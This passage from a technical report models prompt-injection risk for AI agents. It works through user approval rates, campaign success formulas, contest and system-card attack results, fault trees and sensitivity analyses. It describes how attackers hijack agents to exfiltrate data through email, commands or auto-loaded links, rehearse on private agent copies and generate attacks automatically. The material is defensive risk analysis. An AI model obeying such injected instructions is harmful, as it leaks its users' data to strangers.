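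A developer who answered 100 detailed prompts a day at 33 seconds each would spend 55 minutes on approvals, and would probably start skimming. The volunteers answered only 12 each, after two for practice, so 24% is an optimistic value of v for a heavy user. A sensible operator would use the detailed prompt only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives the best case. It rebuilt security incidents and had a simulated user confirm the agents' actions, and none of the five models caused harm. However, a simulated user doesn't get bored, and the paper did not test an attacker who tried to get around the confirmation step. The result shows that an attentive reviewer can make v very small, but not how attentive a real one will be.

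### Noticing in time to undo the harm

The user may still discover the action after it has run. Li and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that attackers had already compromised. Each person completed three tasks, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate, and then answered a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual. Of those warned only once, at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, including people who were unsure. A constant reminder beside the agent's replies raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%.

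The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups. If the smaller size of 60 is right for the alert group, the 95% interval for the share who noticed runs from about 16% to 37%. The average also combines very different results. With web searches, where an answer is easy to check, the alert raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. With the email agent, which leaked information and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

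Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed by the end of a roughly 40-minute session, so the study cannot show how many would have found out a day or a week later. Users need records to find out later, but only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. Users' own accounts of their vigilance are a poor substitute for records, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users often don't realise when their oversight lapses.

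Interruptions are some evidence that users watch the agent as it works. New Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. But none of the five most common reasons for interrupting that Anthropic lists concerns security; the top one is to supply missing technical context or corrections. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so an attack can finish before the user checks what the agent is doing.

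How much noticing helps depends on whether the action is reversible. Suppose a bank can recall a transfer within a day, recalls always work, and 30% of customers notice a fraudulent transfer by then. Noticing would reduce h for fraudulent transfers by 30%. It would not reduce h for stolen documents, because the disclosure cannot be undone. Deleted files fall somewhere in between, depending on the backups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems make reversibility clearer before the user decides.

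Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. This is a poor estimate of the chance that a successful attack does lasting damage. It is based on a model's judgments of ordinary work, whereas an attacker chooses the action and will often prefer one that nobody can undo.

### Phishing as a stand-in

Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails and record how many people click, how many report the email and how quickly the first report arrives. The click rate corresponds more closely to model compliance than to v, even though v also involves a person agreeing to something harmful. A click is a reader's response to a hostile message, and in an indirect injection the model is that reader.

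As Li and colleagues point out, people have some reason to be suspicious of an unsolicited email, but they have chosen to trust an agent with a task. The owner of the email assistant in the first section sees a summary and perhaps a request for approval, and may never see the stranger's message. That weakens one of the main defences against phishing, which is that a single employee's report can lead the security team to remove the email from everyone else's mailbox.

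A company's own reporting rate is still useful as a rough ceiling. If 20% of its staff report a phishing email they have read, an analyst would need a good reason to assume that more than 20% would report an injection they never saw. For v, a closer equivalent of the phishing drill is to occasionally show staff a fake permission prompt that runs nothing and count the approvals, as Anthropic did.

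### The same compliance rate with different permissions

Suppose a model receives 1,000 hostile emails and obeys 200 of them by trying to forward documents, and that half of the documents that get out are worth stealing. The two approval rates below come from Anthropic's testers and from the best prompt in Hossain's study, and the other figures are invented.

| | Read-only access | Approval, informative prompts | Approval, habitual clicking | Full autonomy |
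|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Action goes through | 0% | 24% | 86% | 100% |
| Documents forwarded | 0 | 48 | 172 | 200 |
| Harmful thefts | 0 | 24 | 86 | 100 |

Requiring approval from a user who approves out of habit prevents 14 of the 100 thefts. Under full autonomy, reducing the model's compliance rate from 20% to 17% would prevent about as many. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail prevents all 100, though it could still give its owner a misleading summary.

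The table keeps exposure fixed at 1,000, which probably understates the risk of full autonomy. People give agents more freedom so that the agents can do more work unattended. At the same rates, an agent that reads three times as much email from strangers would be involved in 300 thefts.

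## Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

The last table gives the number of thefts from 1,000 emails, regardless of who sent them. But an attacker who wants one company's documents needs to succeed only once, and can try again after each failure. The campaign success rate is the probability that at least one of these attempts works.

### The campaign formula

Let p now be the probability that one attempt succeeds from launch to harm, rather than the probability of passing the permission stage alone. If p is the same every time, whatever happened before, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So:

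campaign success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.8% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Now suppose that 10% of targets have a p of 8% and the other 90% can't be broken. The average p is still 0.8%. A hundred attempts on each target will almost certainly break the vulnerable ones, so only about 10% of targets are broken. The expected number of successes is 0.8 per target in both cases, but in the second case they are all on the vulnerable targets, about eight on each.

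In the second case, each failure is also evidence that the target is one of the resistant ones. After 20 failures, the probability that the target is vulnerable has dropped from 10% to 2%, and the next attempt has a 0.16% chance of working instead of 0.8%. The exact formula allows for such changes:

campaign success rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here each p is the probability that an attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Differences between targets make the later probabilities smaller, and an attacker who learns from failure makes them larger. If the attacker learns nothing and draws every attempt from the same pool, putting the average rate into the simple formula gives an estimate of the share of targets successfully attacked that is either correct or too high.

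### Differences between runs, targets and attacks

The same email can fail on one attempt and work on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. The simple formula fits only this kind of variation. Success also depends on the target's filters, permissions and tasks, and on the attack itself, since one wording may work nearly every time and another never.

The invented cases below all have 100 attempts and an average success rate of 0.8%.

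| What varies | How the attacker spends 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Only luck between runs | Any way | 55% |
| Targets: 10% have a p of 8%, the rest 0 | All on one target | 10% |
| Targets: 10% have a p of 8%, the rest 0 | One on each of 100 targets | 55% |
| Attacks: 1% of them work 80% of the time, the rest never | The same attack every time | 1% |
| Attacks: 1% of them work 80% of the time, the rest never | A new attack every time | 55% |

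The simple formula therefore works for an attacker who tries many companies and doesn't care which one is compromised, but not for one who keeps sending the same text to the same company. The fourth row also applies to an attacker who sends one text to 100 companies that use the same model. This attacker has a 99% chance of compromising none of them and a 1% chance of compromising about 80.

Real tests show this clustering. In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

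### Teams in the LLMail-Inject contest

Fewer than 1% of phase 1 submissions succeeded, but 16.6% of the teams that tried level 4 against GPT-4o-mini with every defence switched on eventually succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer this team success rate to the share of submissions that succeeded, because teams often practised on one set-up and reused the finished attack on others. The share for each set-up therefore depends partly on whether teams practised on it.

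| Defence | Teams that succeeded (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) | Average tries before first success (all levels) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 426 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 519 |
| Model acting as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 948 |
| All together | 16.6% | – | – |

Successful teams needed, on average, nearly six times as many tries to get past the judge as to get past the text classifier. But these averages leave out every team that gave up, so they understate the work a typical team would need.

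If all teams had the same constant chance of success on every try, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the text classifier it is almost five times the average, because some teams got through quickly while others needed hundreds or thousands of tries. Pooling different levels also adds to the spread. Most of the successful teams probably needed fewer than 506 attempts, so it would be a mistake for an operator to read 506 as the number that the judge can withstand.

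The full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini held throughout phase 2, but that phase used only levels 1 and 2, so it did not repeat the level 4 test that 16.6% of teams had passed. It's also hard to infer from the lack of successes how well the defences would hold against a long campaign. The 24 set-ups in phase 2 received an average of about 3,800 submissions each. If the two relevant set-ups each received that many, zero successes in 7,600 submissions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.04% per submission. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

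### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive test lets attackers study the model and change their methods. In CAISI's January 2025 work on agent hijacking, the strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some tasks from the benchmark's simulated office environment and holding out others for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments.

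The model is old, so neither percentage describes current agents, but the size of the gap is still a reason to be cautious about low scores on public benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite results in which GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of attacks on several agent benchmarks, yet it followed about 23% of the replayed contest attacks. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed as well as the attacks.

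Attackers can also automate the adaptation. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one model wrote attacks and another scored how close each came to succeeding, so that the first could improve them. Against GPT-5, the attacks succeeded about 5% of the time, but Success@4, which measures success over four independent attempts, was 30%. An operator who saw only the 5% figure could badly underestimate the risk from an attacker with as few as four tries.

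Public competitions bring in more attackers. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports that the competition against 13 models mentioned in the first section had 464 participants, who also had to keep the user from noticing the attack. The share of attempts that succeed is hard to use as an attack rate, because participants choose which models to attack and how long to persist. The attacks are still useful because researchers can replay them on other models.

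Gray Swan has built a benchmark this way, and its results for one model show how quickly a fixed list of attacks can become outdated. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The later test also included requests that a safety classifier had passed to an older model, which may explain some of the rise.

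### Figures from developers' system cards

A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts, so most of the figures here come from Anthropic.

The table gives results from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, with the models reasoning before they answered. Anthropic announced newer versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 in coding and in computer use, where the agent operates a screen. In all three settings, the safeguards included "probes" that check incoming content for injections. Only the browser also had auto mode's action classifier.

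| Surface and model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios broken at least once, off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken at least once, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding with a stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
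| Coding with a stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised its success rate against Opus 5 on the same 40 scenarios from 2.68% to 90.93%. A compliance rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and an analyst who takes one from a system card is assuming that real attackers are as skilled as the one tested.

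Both versions of Shade had trained on the scenarios they were tested on. Anthropic considers the stronger test a useful stress test but doesn't expect real attackers to have that advantage. By contrast, testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones, so the zeros with auto mode don't measure how well it would resist attackers who had studied it.

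The coding results for Fable 5.1 mostly measure the older Opus 4.8, because a classifier sends it requests that look related to hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first coding test. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is a fair figure for the product on these tasks, but not for Fable 5.1 alone.

Safeguards can look much more effective on one attempt than on many. Against the first version of Shade, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by 85%, but the number of broken scenarios by only 59%. Against the stronger version, they cut the share of successful attempts by 80% but protected none of the 40 scenarios. This is because an attacker who succeeds 18% of the time will usually succeed well within 200 tries.

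The cards' results can also be used to check the campaign formula. When Opus 5 did computer-use tasks without reasoning first, 3.57% of attack attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 per scenario at that rate would almost certainly have broken all 14 scenarios, but the attacks broke only 4. In the browser, the formula gives 26 broken scenarios for Fable 5.1, and the actual number was 10.

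The browser hijacking rate that made a headline for Opus 4.8 is another example. The exact figure in Anthropic's July card, 31.5%, is the share of attempts that succeeded, with 10 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios (63%), while the formula would give 126. With auto mode on, attacks succeeded in one scenario (less than 1%). All three percentages are correct for the same model and surface.

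Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks allows fewer tries. In its September results, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for 10 and 1.0% for 15. Over 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero for other tools. Among other developers' models, the most robust, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 ran without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some of theirs.

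### What limits the number of attempts

All 200 attempts in the coding test are exposures, meaning that they reached the model. In the email example from the first section, only 15% of messages did. An attacker would have to send one company about 1,300 emails to get 200 in front of its assistant, and someone should notice that many.

Detection can limit a campaign more than the attacker's patience does. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability s of getting the attacker blocked for good. The campaign then ends either in success or in a block, and the chance that it ends in success, however long the attacker is willing to continue, is:

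p / (p + s(1 − p))

With p = 0.8%, the attacker has a 45% chance of eventually succeeding if s is 1%, and a 14% chance if s is 5%. Without detection, the chance would approach 100% with repeated attempts. An attacker who can open a new account after every block has a much lower s than the operator would estimate from its logs.

To adapt, attackers also need to know why they failed. Unlike the contest participants, a stranger who emails a company's assistant may learn only that no documents arrived, which could mean that a filter caught the message, the model ignored it or the owner refused permission. Each attempt also takes some time and money, though planting a document in a search cost only 21 cents per query.

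Several things remove these limits, the most important of which is probably practice on a private copy of the agent. Anyone can subscribe to the same commercial agent, try thousands of attacks on their own account and send the victim only the one that works. The victim's logs then show a single attempt, but the practice has made that attempt more likely to succeed. The victim cannot see the practice, though the model's developer might notice it.

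An attacker can also practise on a different model if the attacks transfer. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* likewise found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Practising on a free model on a home computer may therefore be little help in attacking a leading one.

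Automation lets attackers produce new attacks with little effort. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 emails, without feedback or revision, from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. Ten of them worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on GPT-5.4-mini. A 2% success rate is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can generate thousands of emails than to one who writes each by hand.

An attacker can also try many targets. As Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes without the attacker choosing a victim. Each company sees only one attempt, so lockouts and limits on repeated messages from one sender don't help unless the companies share information or their mail provider compares messages across them.

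### Average, curve or worst case

The expected number of harms can be calculated from the average success rate even if the attacks aren't independent. The average has to cover the same attackers and targets as the estimate. If 1,000 strangers each get one attack in front of a coding agent that runs Opus 5 with probes, the card's 0.39% implies that the agent would obey about four times. Most strangers would probably do worse than an attacker trained on the exact tasks, so four is more likely to be too high than too low, unless many of them reuse a well-developed attack.

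To estimate the chance that one determined attacker gets through, an analyst needs a curve showing the share of targets broken after k attempts. The curve should be measured at several values of k, because the formula can be far off when it starts from a single-attempt rate. For the same agent and 200 attempts, the formula gives 54%, while the measured share was 28% (11 of 40 scenarios). The analyst should read the curve at the number of attempts that the operator's detection and lockouts would realistically allow, which may be far below 200.

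The worst case for this agent, measured with the strongest attacker tested and as many attempts as the test allowed, is 40 out of 40. That is a good reason not to give the agent access to anything whose loss would be unacceptable. To use the result in estimating a yearly rate, an analyst would also have to estimate how often an attacker of that skill picks this target.

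## Combining the stages into one estimate

An analyst who has a rate for each stage can combine them using an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one attack and follows it forward to every way it can end. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a leak of customer data, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Event trees are better for estimating how often one kind of attack succeeds, and fault trees are better for estimating the chance of a loss that several kinds of attack could cause.

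Both methods became prominent through nuclear safety. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first to use both on a large scale. The study's engineers broke a catastrophic accident into smaller events, estimated a probability for each and combined the probabilities.

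### An event tree for one attack

An event tree for a reactor might start with a loss of coolant and branch on whether each safety system works. For an agent, the tree starts with the launch of an attack and branches at each of the five later stages. The 1,000 emails in the first section's example end in six ways:

| Where the attack ends | Emails | Share of all sent |
|---|---|---|
| It never reaches the assistant | 400 | 40% |
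| A filter blocks it | 450 | 45% |
| The model ignores it | 120 | 12% |
| The permission rules or the owner stop the action | 18 | 1.8% |
| The action runs but does no harm | 6 | 0.6% |
| The action runs and does harm | 6 | 0.6% |

The last row matches the formula's result of 0.6%. The operator can use the other rows to see which failed attacks would leave a trace. If the filter and the permission system keep logs, the operator has records of 468 failed attacks, but perhaps none of the 120 that the model ignored.

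A tree can also split a stage that the formula treats as one number. The permission rate here is 40%, or 12 of 30 actions. Suppose 10 of those 12 ran without the agent asking anyone, and the owner approved the other two. Better permission prompts could then prevent at most two of the 12, which nobody could tell from the 40% alone.

### A fault tree for stolen data

Fault trees came out of US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success. Because of that result, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

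The fault tree below is for a company whose assistant reads email, web pages and shared documents. The probabilities are invented. Each surface's probability covers one year, and each exit's probability is the chance that it works when the agent tries it.

- **Customer data leaves the company** (AND gate)
  - The agent obeys an instruction to take data (OR gate)
    - from an email: 4%
    - from a web page: 1%
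    - from a shared document: 2%
  - The data has a way out (OR gate)
    - an email to an outside address: 50%
    - a command that contacts an outside server: 30%
    - a link in the agent's reply that the chat program loads by itself: 20%

The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. The event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. For two events:

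P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and the chance that both happen is a × b. Assuming independence, the chance that the agent obeys at least one hostile instruction is 1 − (0.96 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 6.9%. The chance that at least one exit works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8), or 72%. Multiplying the two gives a 4.9% chance of losing data that year.

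A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the outcome at the top of the tree. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines a minimal cut set as one that contains no smaller cut set. In this tree, each of the nine minimal cut sets pairs one surface with one exit, such as a hostile email and an outgoing email. Blocking commands that contact outside servers removes three of them, but data can still leave through the other six, so the chance of a loss falls only from 4.9% to 4.1%.

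Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives a quick estimate of the total. Here the sum is 7% rather than the correct 4.9%, because it counts a year more than once if several exits would have worked that year. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the shortcut accurate when most basic events have probabilities below 10%, but three of the six events here have probabilities of 10% or more.

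They also warn that analysts more often make fault trees too detailed than too simple. A valve has over a hundred parts, but if the only data are on whole valves, splitting the valve into parts only adds uncertainty. Likewise, if a benchmark measured only whether the model complied, an analyst should not split compliance into noticing the instruction, believing it and deciding to act.

### Attackers choose their route

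Unlike a failing pump, an attacker looks for the easiest way in. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes attacks with AND and OR nodes and gives each step a cost as well as, or instead of, a probability. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the attacker switches to another method that costs $60,000.

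The same thing can happen in the data-theft tree. An attacker who tries every exit has the 72% chance calculated above. One who knows the system and uses only the best exit, email, has a 50% chance, which makes the yearly risk 3.4%. Blocking outside commands would not reduce this risk.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for a more realistic system. It modelled a developer who uses the OpenClaw agent to answer customer email, and a malicious customer who wants other customers' records. The attack needs both a successful injection and a way to send the records out. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands left the risk at "very high", because the agent could still send email and put links in its replies. The rating fell to "moderate" only when the developer also restricted outgoing email to approved addresses and removed suspicious links from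 replies. None of these measures made the injection less likely.

Their ratings are expert judgements, not probabilities. They combine the ratings by taking the highest among alternatives and the lowest among steps that must all succeed. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk when there are several moderate paths. For example, ten independent surfaces with a 4% chance each would count as 4% under this rule, although the chance that at least one works is 34%.

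Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use an AND gate whose inputs must happen in a set order. In one of their trees for a healthcare assistant, the attacker must gain control of what enters the prompt before an injection can leak patient records. Many of their attack paths run through the same few points, so a defence at one of them weakens several paths at once. They score each path by how easy it is to exploit, which helps rank defences but does not give an expected number of thefts per year.

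### Failures that are not independent

The safest way to combine stages is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula for the six stages is this rule applied to five events. When nobody has measured a stage on the attacks that survived the earlier ones, most people multiply the separate rates. Jackson and colleagues say most current AI risk models assume independence, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Checking for independence is a lot of work, since even five probabilities make ten pairs that could be related.

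An analyst who knows only the separate probabilities a and b can still put limits on the answer:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when a and b add up to more than 1, because the two events must then overlap. In the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest, the defences missed 50% of the emails and the model would have obeyed 6.7%, so the limits are 0 and 6.7%. The product of the two rates (3.4%) and the true figure (0.8%) both fall between these limits.

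The upper limit is more useful for several filters in a row. The best of the contest's four detectors missed 0.6% of the attacks, so all four together could not have missed more than that. They actually missed 0.2%, which is a third of the limit but about thirty times the product of the four miss rates. When detectors may share weaknesses, the miss rate of the best one can be a better estimate than the product.

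For an OR gate whose inputs have probabilities a and b, the output probability lies between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b). In the data-theft tree, the chance that the agent obeys an instruction from at least one of the three surfaces must be between 4% and 7%, however the surfaces are related. Dependence therefore matters much less when any one of a few unlikely events is enough than when several defences must all fail.

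A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several defences at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give examples from machinery, such as a shared design flaw or a maintenance error that leaves several valves in the wrong position. The equivalents for an agent include two filters built on the same model, or a bad settings file that switches both filters off. If the analyst can name the cause, they should give it its own place in the tree. Suppose two independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, and a settings error disables both 1% of the time. The chance that both miss an attack is about 0.01 + 0.05², or 1.25%, and most of that comes from the settings error.

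Engineers use the beta-factor model for shared causes that they cannot name. It assumes that a fraction β of each defence's failures come from a cause that defeats all of the defences, and that the rest are independent. For two defences that each fail with probability q:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Yang's two model judges, described in the section on filters, each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both. These figures fit a β of about 0.47, meaning that nearly half of each judge's misses came from a shared cause. Adding a third judge of the same kind changes the square to a cube, and the predicted joint miss rate falls only from 5.2% to 4.9%. The β model is probably too pessimistic about the third judge, because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every defence. It is still much closer to the truth than assuming independence, which predicts that all three would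 miss only 0.1%.

### Case A: injections on ordinary web pages

If an agent read 10,000 randomly chosen web pages a year, it would meet about 0.08 injections a year at the crawl rate Khodayari and colleagues found, one affected page in 124,000. At their highest compliance rate, 8% for small models reading plain text, it would follow 0.0065 injected instructions a year. A million such agents would follow about 6,500 a year.

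Most of the 6,500 would do no damage, since few of the injections contain harmful instructions. The table corrects for this and adds the missing stages.

| Step | Value | Basis | Left, per million agents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 10,000 per agent | Assumed | 10 billion |
| Page has an injection that aims to run a command or steal data | 0.1 per million | Measured, but assumes the crawl has the same mix of injections as the full set | 1,000 |
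| Injection passes the filters | 50% | Assumed | 500 |
| Model complies | 8% | Measured on summaries; assumed for harmful actions | 40 |
| Action goes through | 90% | From approval data for a coding agent; assumed for browsing | 36 |
| Harm follows | 50% | Assumed | 18 |

The result is 18 harms a year per million agents, about 350 times fewer than the 6,500 instructions the agents followed. Leaving out the harmless injections reduces the estimate by a factor of about 80, and the other corrections reduce it by a further factor of a little over four.

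We don't need to reduce the exposure further for injections in HTTP headers, because the 8% already counts those as attacks the model didn't follow. Applying one month's crawl to a whole year is also reasonable, because when Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages, 66% already had an injection a year earlier.

The harms would probably cluster in time. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their data, and a million agents may run on only a few models. If someone posted a new template on a popular site and it defeated one of those models, thousands of agents could fail in one day after years with almost no harm.

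### Case B: one email to one company

In the second case, an attacker sends a single email to a company whose assistant searches a shared mailbox to answer employees' questions. The search passes the five best matches to the model. The attacker wants the assistant to forward a confidential document. The inputs are:

- **The question:** there is a 50% chance that an employee asks the question the attacker prepared for (assumed).
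- **Delivery:** the search returns the email at most 0.3% of the time if the text is ordinary, at most 30% if the attacker optimised it for the wrong embedding model, and 95% if for the right one. These figures come from tests on research collections. The 0.3% is the 95% upper limit after no successes in 1,100 queries.
- **Filtering:** a weak filter misses 57.5% of attacks and a strong one 3.5%. These are the rates for the text classifier and the model judge in the second phase of LLMail-Inject.
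- **Compliance:** the model obeys 25% of the time. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) measured this rate for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 600 injections in retrieved text. GPT-5 obeyed a similar share of the replayed contest emails.
- **Permission:** the employee approves the action 86% of the time, as Anthropic's paid testers did (assumed to apply here).
- **Harm:** half of the forwarded documents are worth stealing (assumed).

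Multiplying these gives the chance that the one email succeeds.

| How the email reaches the model | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Search, ordinary text | Under 0.01% | Under 0.001% |
| Search, text optimised for the wrong embedding model | Up to 0.9% | Up to 0.06% |
| Search, text optimised for the right embedding model | 2.9% | 0.18% |
| No search: the assistant reads every message | 6.2% | 0.38% |

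The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, but no company faces the whole range, because each knows which filter it runs and whether its assistant searches the mailbox or reads everything. An attacker with no skill at manipulating searches does better against an assistant that reads everything than a skilled attacker does against one that searches.

These results depend on how often the filter and the model fail on the same emails. The contest's miss rates come from emails that its own models obeyed, and another model may obey different ones. If nothing is known about the overlap, the chance that an email passes the strong filter and the model obeys it could be anywhere from 0 to 3.5%, whereas multiplying the two rates gives 0.9%. The 0.38% in the table could then be as high as 1.5%.

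### Which test to run next

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how much the estimate changes. When the estimate is a product of its inputs, doubling any input doubles the estimate, so a stage's position in the chain doesn't affect its influence. The stage with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values can change the estimate most.

The table starts from 18 harms in case A. In case B, it starts from the 2.9% for optimised text and a weak filter.

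| Stage | Case A, range tried | Harms per million agents per year | Case B, range tried | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.03–3 harmful injections per million pages | 5–540 | Search returns 0.3–95% | 0.009–2.9% |
| Filter misses the attack | 10–90% | 4–32 | 0.2–57.5% | 0.01–2.9% |
| Model complies | 0.6–25% | 1–56 | 0.1–47% | 0.01–5.5% |
| Action goes through | 24–100% | 5–20 | 24–100% | 0.8–3.4% |
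| Harm follows | 10–100% | 4–36 | 10–100% | 0.6–5.9% |

Some of these ranges are judgements. The 3 per million for case A is based on the assumptions that injections have tripled since the crawl and that the phrase search missed nine out of ten. The 0.6% is the average for closed-source models across all four page formats in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. In case B, the ends of the compliance range are the rates for Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's replayed attacks and GPT-5 mini on the contest's attacks.

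Setting every case A input to its lowest value gives 0.004 harms, and setting every input to its highest gives 6,750. The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, an analyst can take the logarithm of each input's high-to-low ratio, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root to get the logarithm of the final estimate's high-to-low ratio. For case A, that ratio is about 1,000, and the range is roughly 0.2 to 170 harms. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 5 rather than 18, mainly because the 8% compliance rate came from the most vulnerable group of models.

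By the same calculation, knowing exactly the rate of harmful injections would reduce the ratio from about 1,000 to 165, compared with about 320 for the compliance rate and about 680 for the filter's miss rate. The best next test for case A is therefore to check a sample of the pages that agents read.

If a sample of 10 million pages contained no harmful injections, the upper limit on their rate would fall from 3 per million pages to 0.3. A vendor with a million agents collects that many pages in about nine hours, though it would need an automatic checker that rarely misses an injection. A company with 100 agents would need ten years, so it would do better to measure compliance by testing its own model on injections that ask for harmful actions.

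In case B, delivery, filtering and compliance can each change the estimate by a factor of several hundred. Much of that range reflects differences between products, so a company that has chosen its model and filter can look up or measure narrower ranges for filtering and compliance. Delivery is then often the least certain stage, because nobody has tested the company's own search. The company can test it with little effort by planting harmless emails optimised for likely questions and counting how often the search returns them. With 200 questions, the result would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

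Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different people supply the inputs. A stable order makes the choice of the next test easier to defend, though it does not prove that the estimate is right. They also point out that two models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which defence would reduce it most.

### What trees handle badly

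Nicoletti and colleagues define a fault tree as having no loops, but agents often work in loops. An agent that obeys a hostile email may send copies to other assistants, as the Morris II worm did in the laboratory. If each compromised assistant compromises r others on average, and r is less than 1, one initial compromise leads to about 1/(1 − r) compromises in total. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the attack can keep spreading until no assistants are left to compromise. An analyst can calculate the total separately and multiply the tree's result by it, but cannot draw the loop as an ordinary branch.

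Memory that lasts between sessions causes a similar problem, because one delivery can lead to many chances of success. In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored 88% of the planted memories, but the end-to-end rate for one later unrelated task was only 2%. If the user gave it 30 such tasks, and each was an independent chance to act on a stored memory, the chance of at least one success would be 44%, so a tree that ends with the first task would miss most of the risk.

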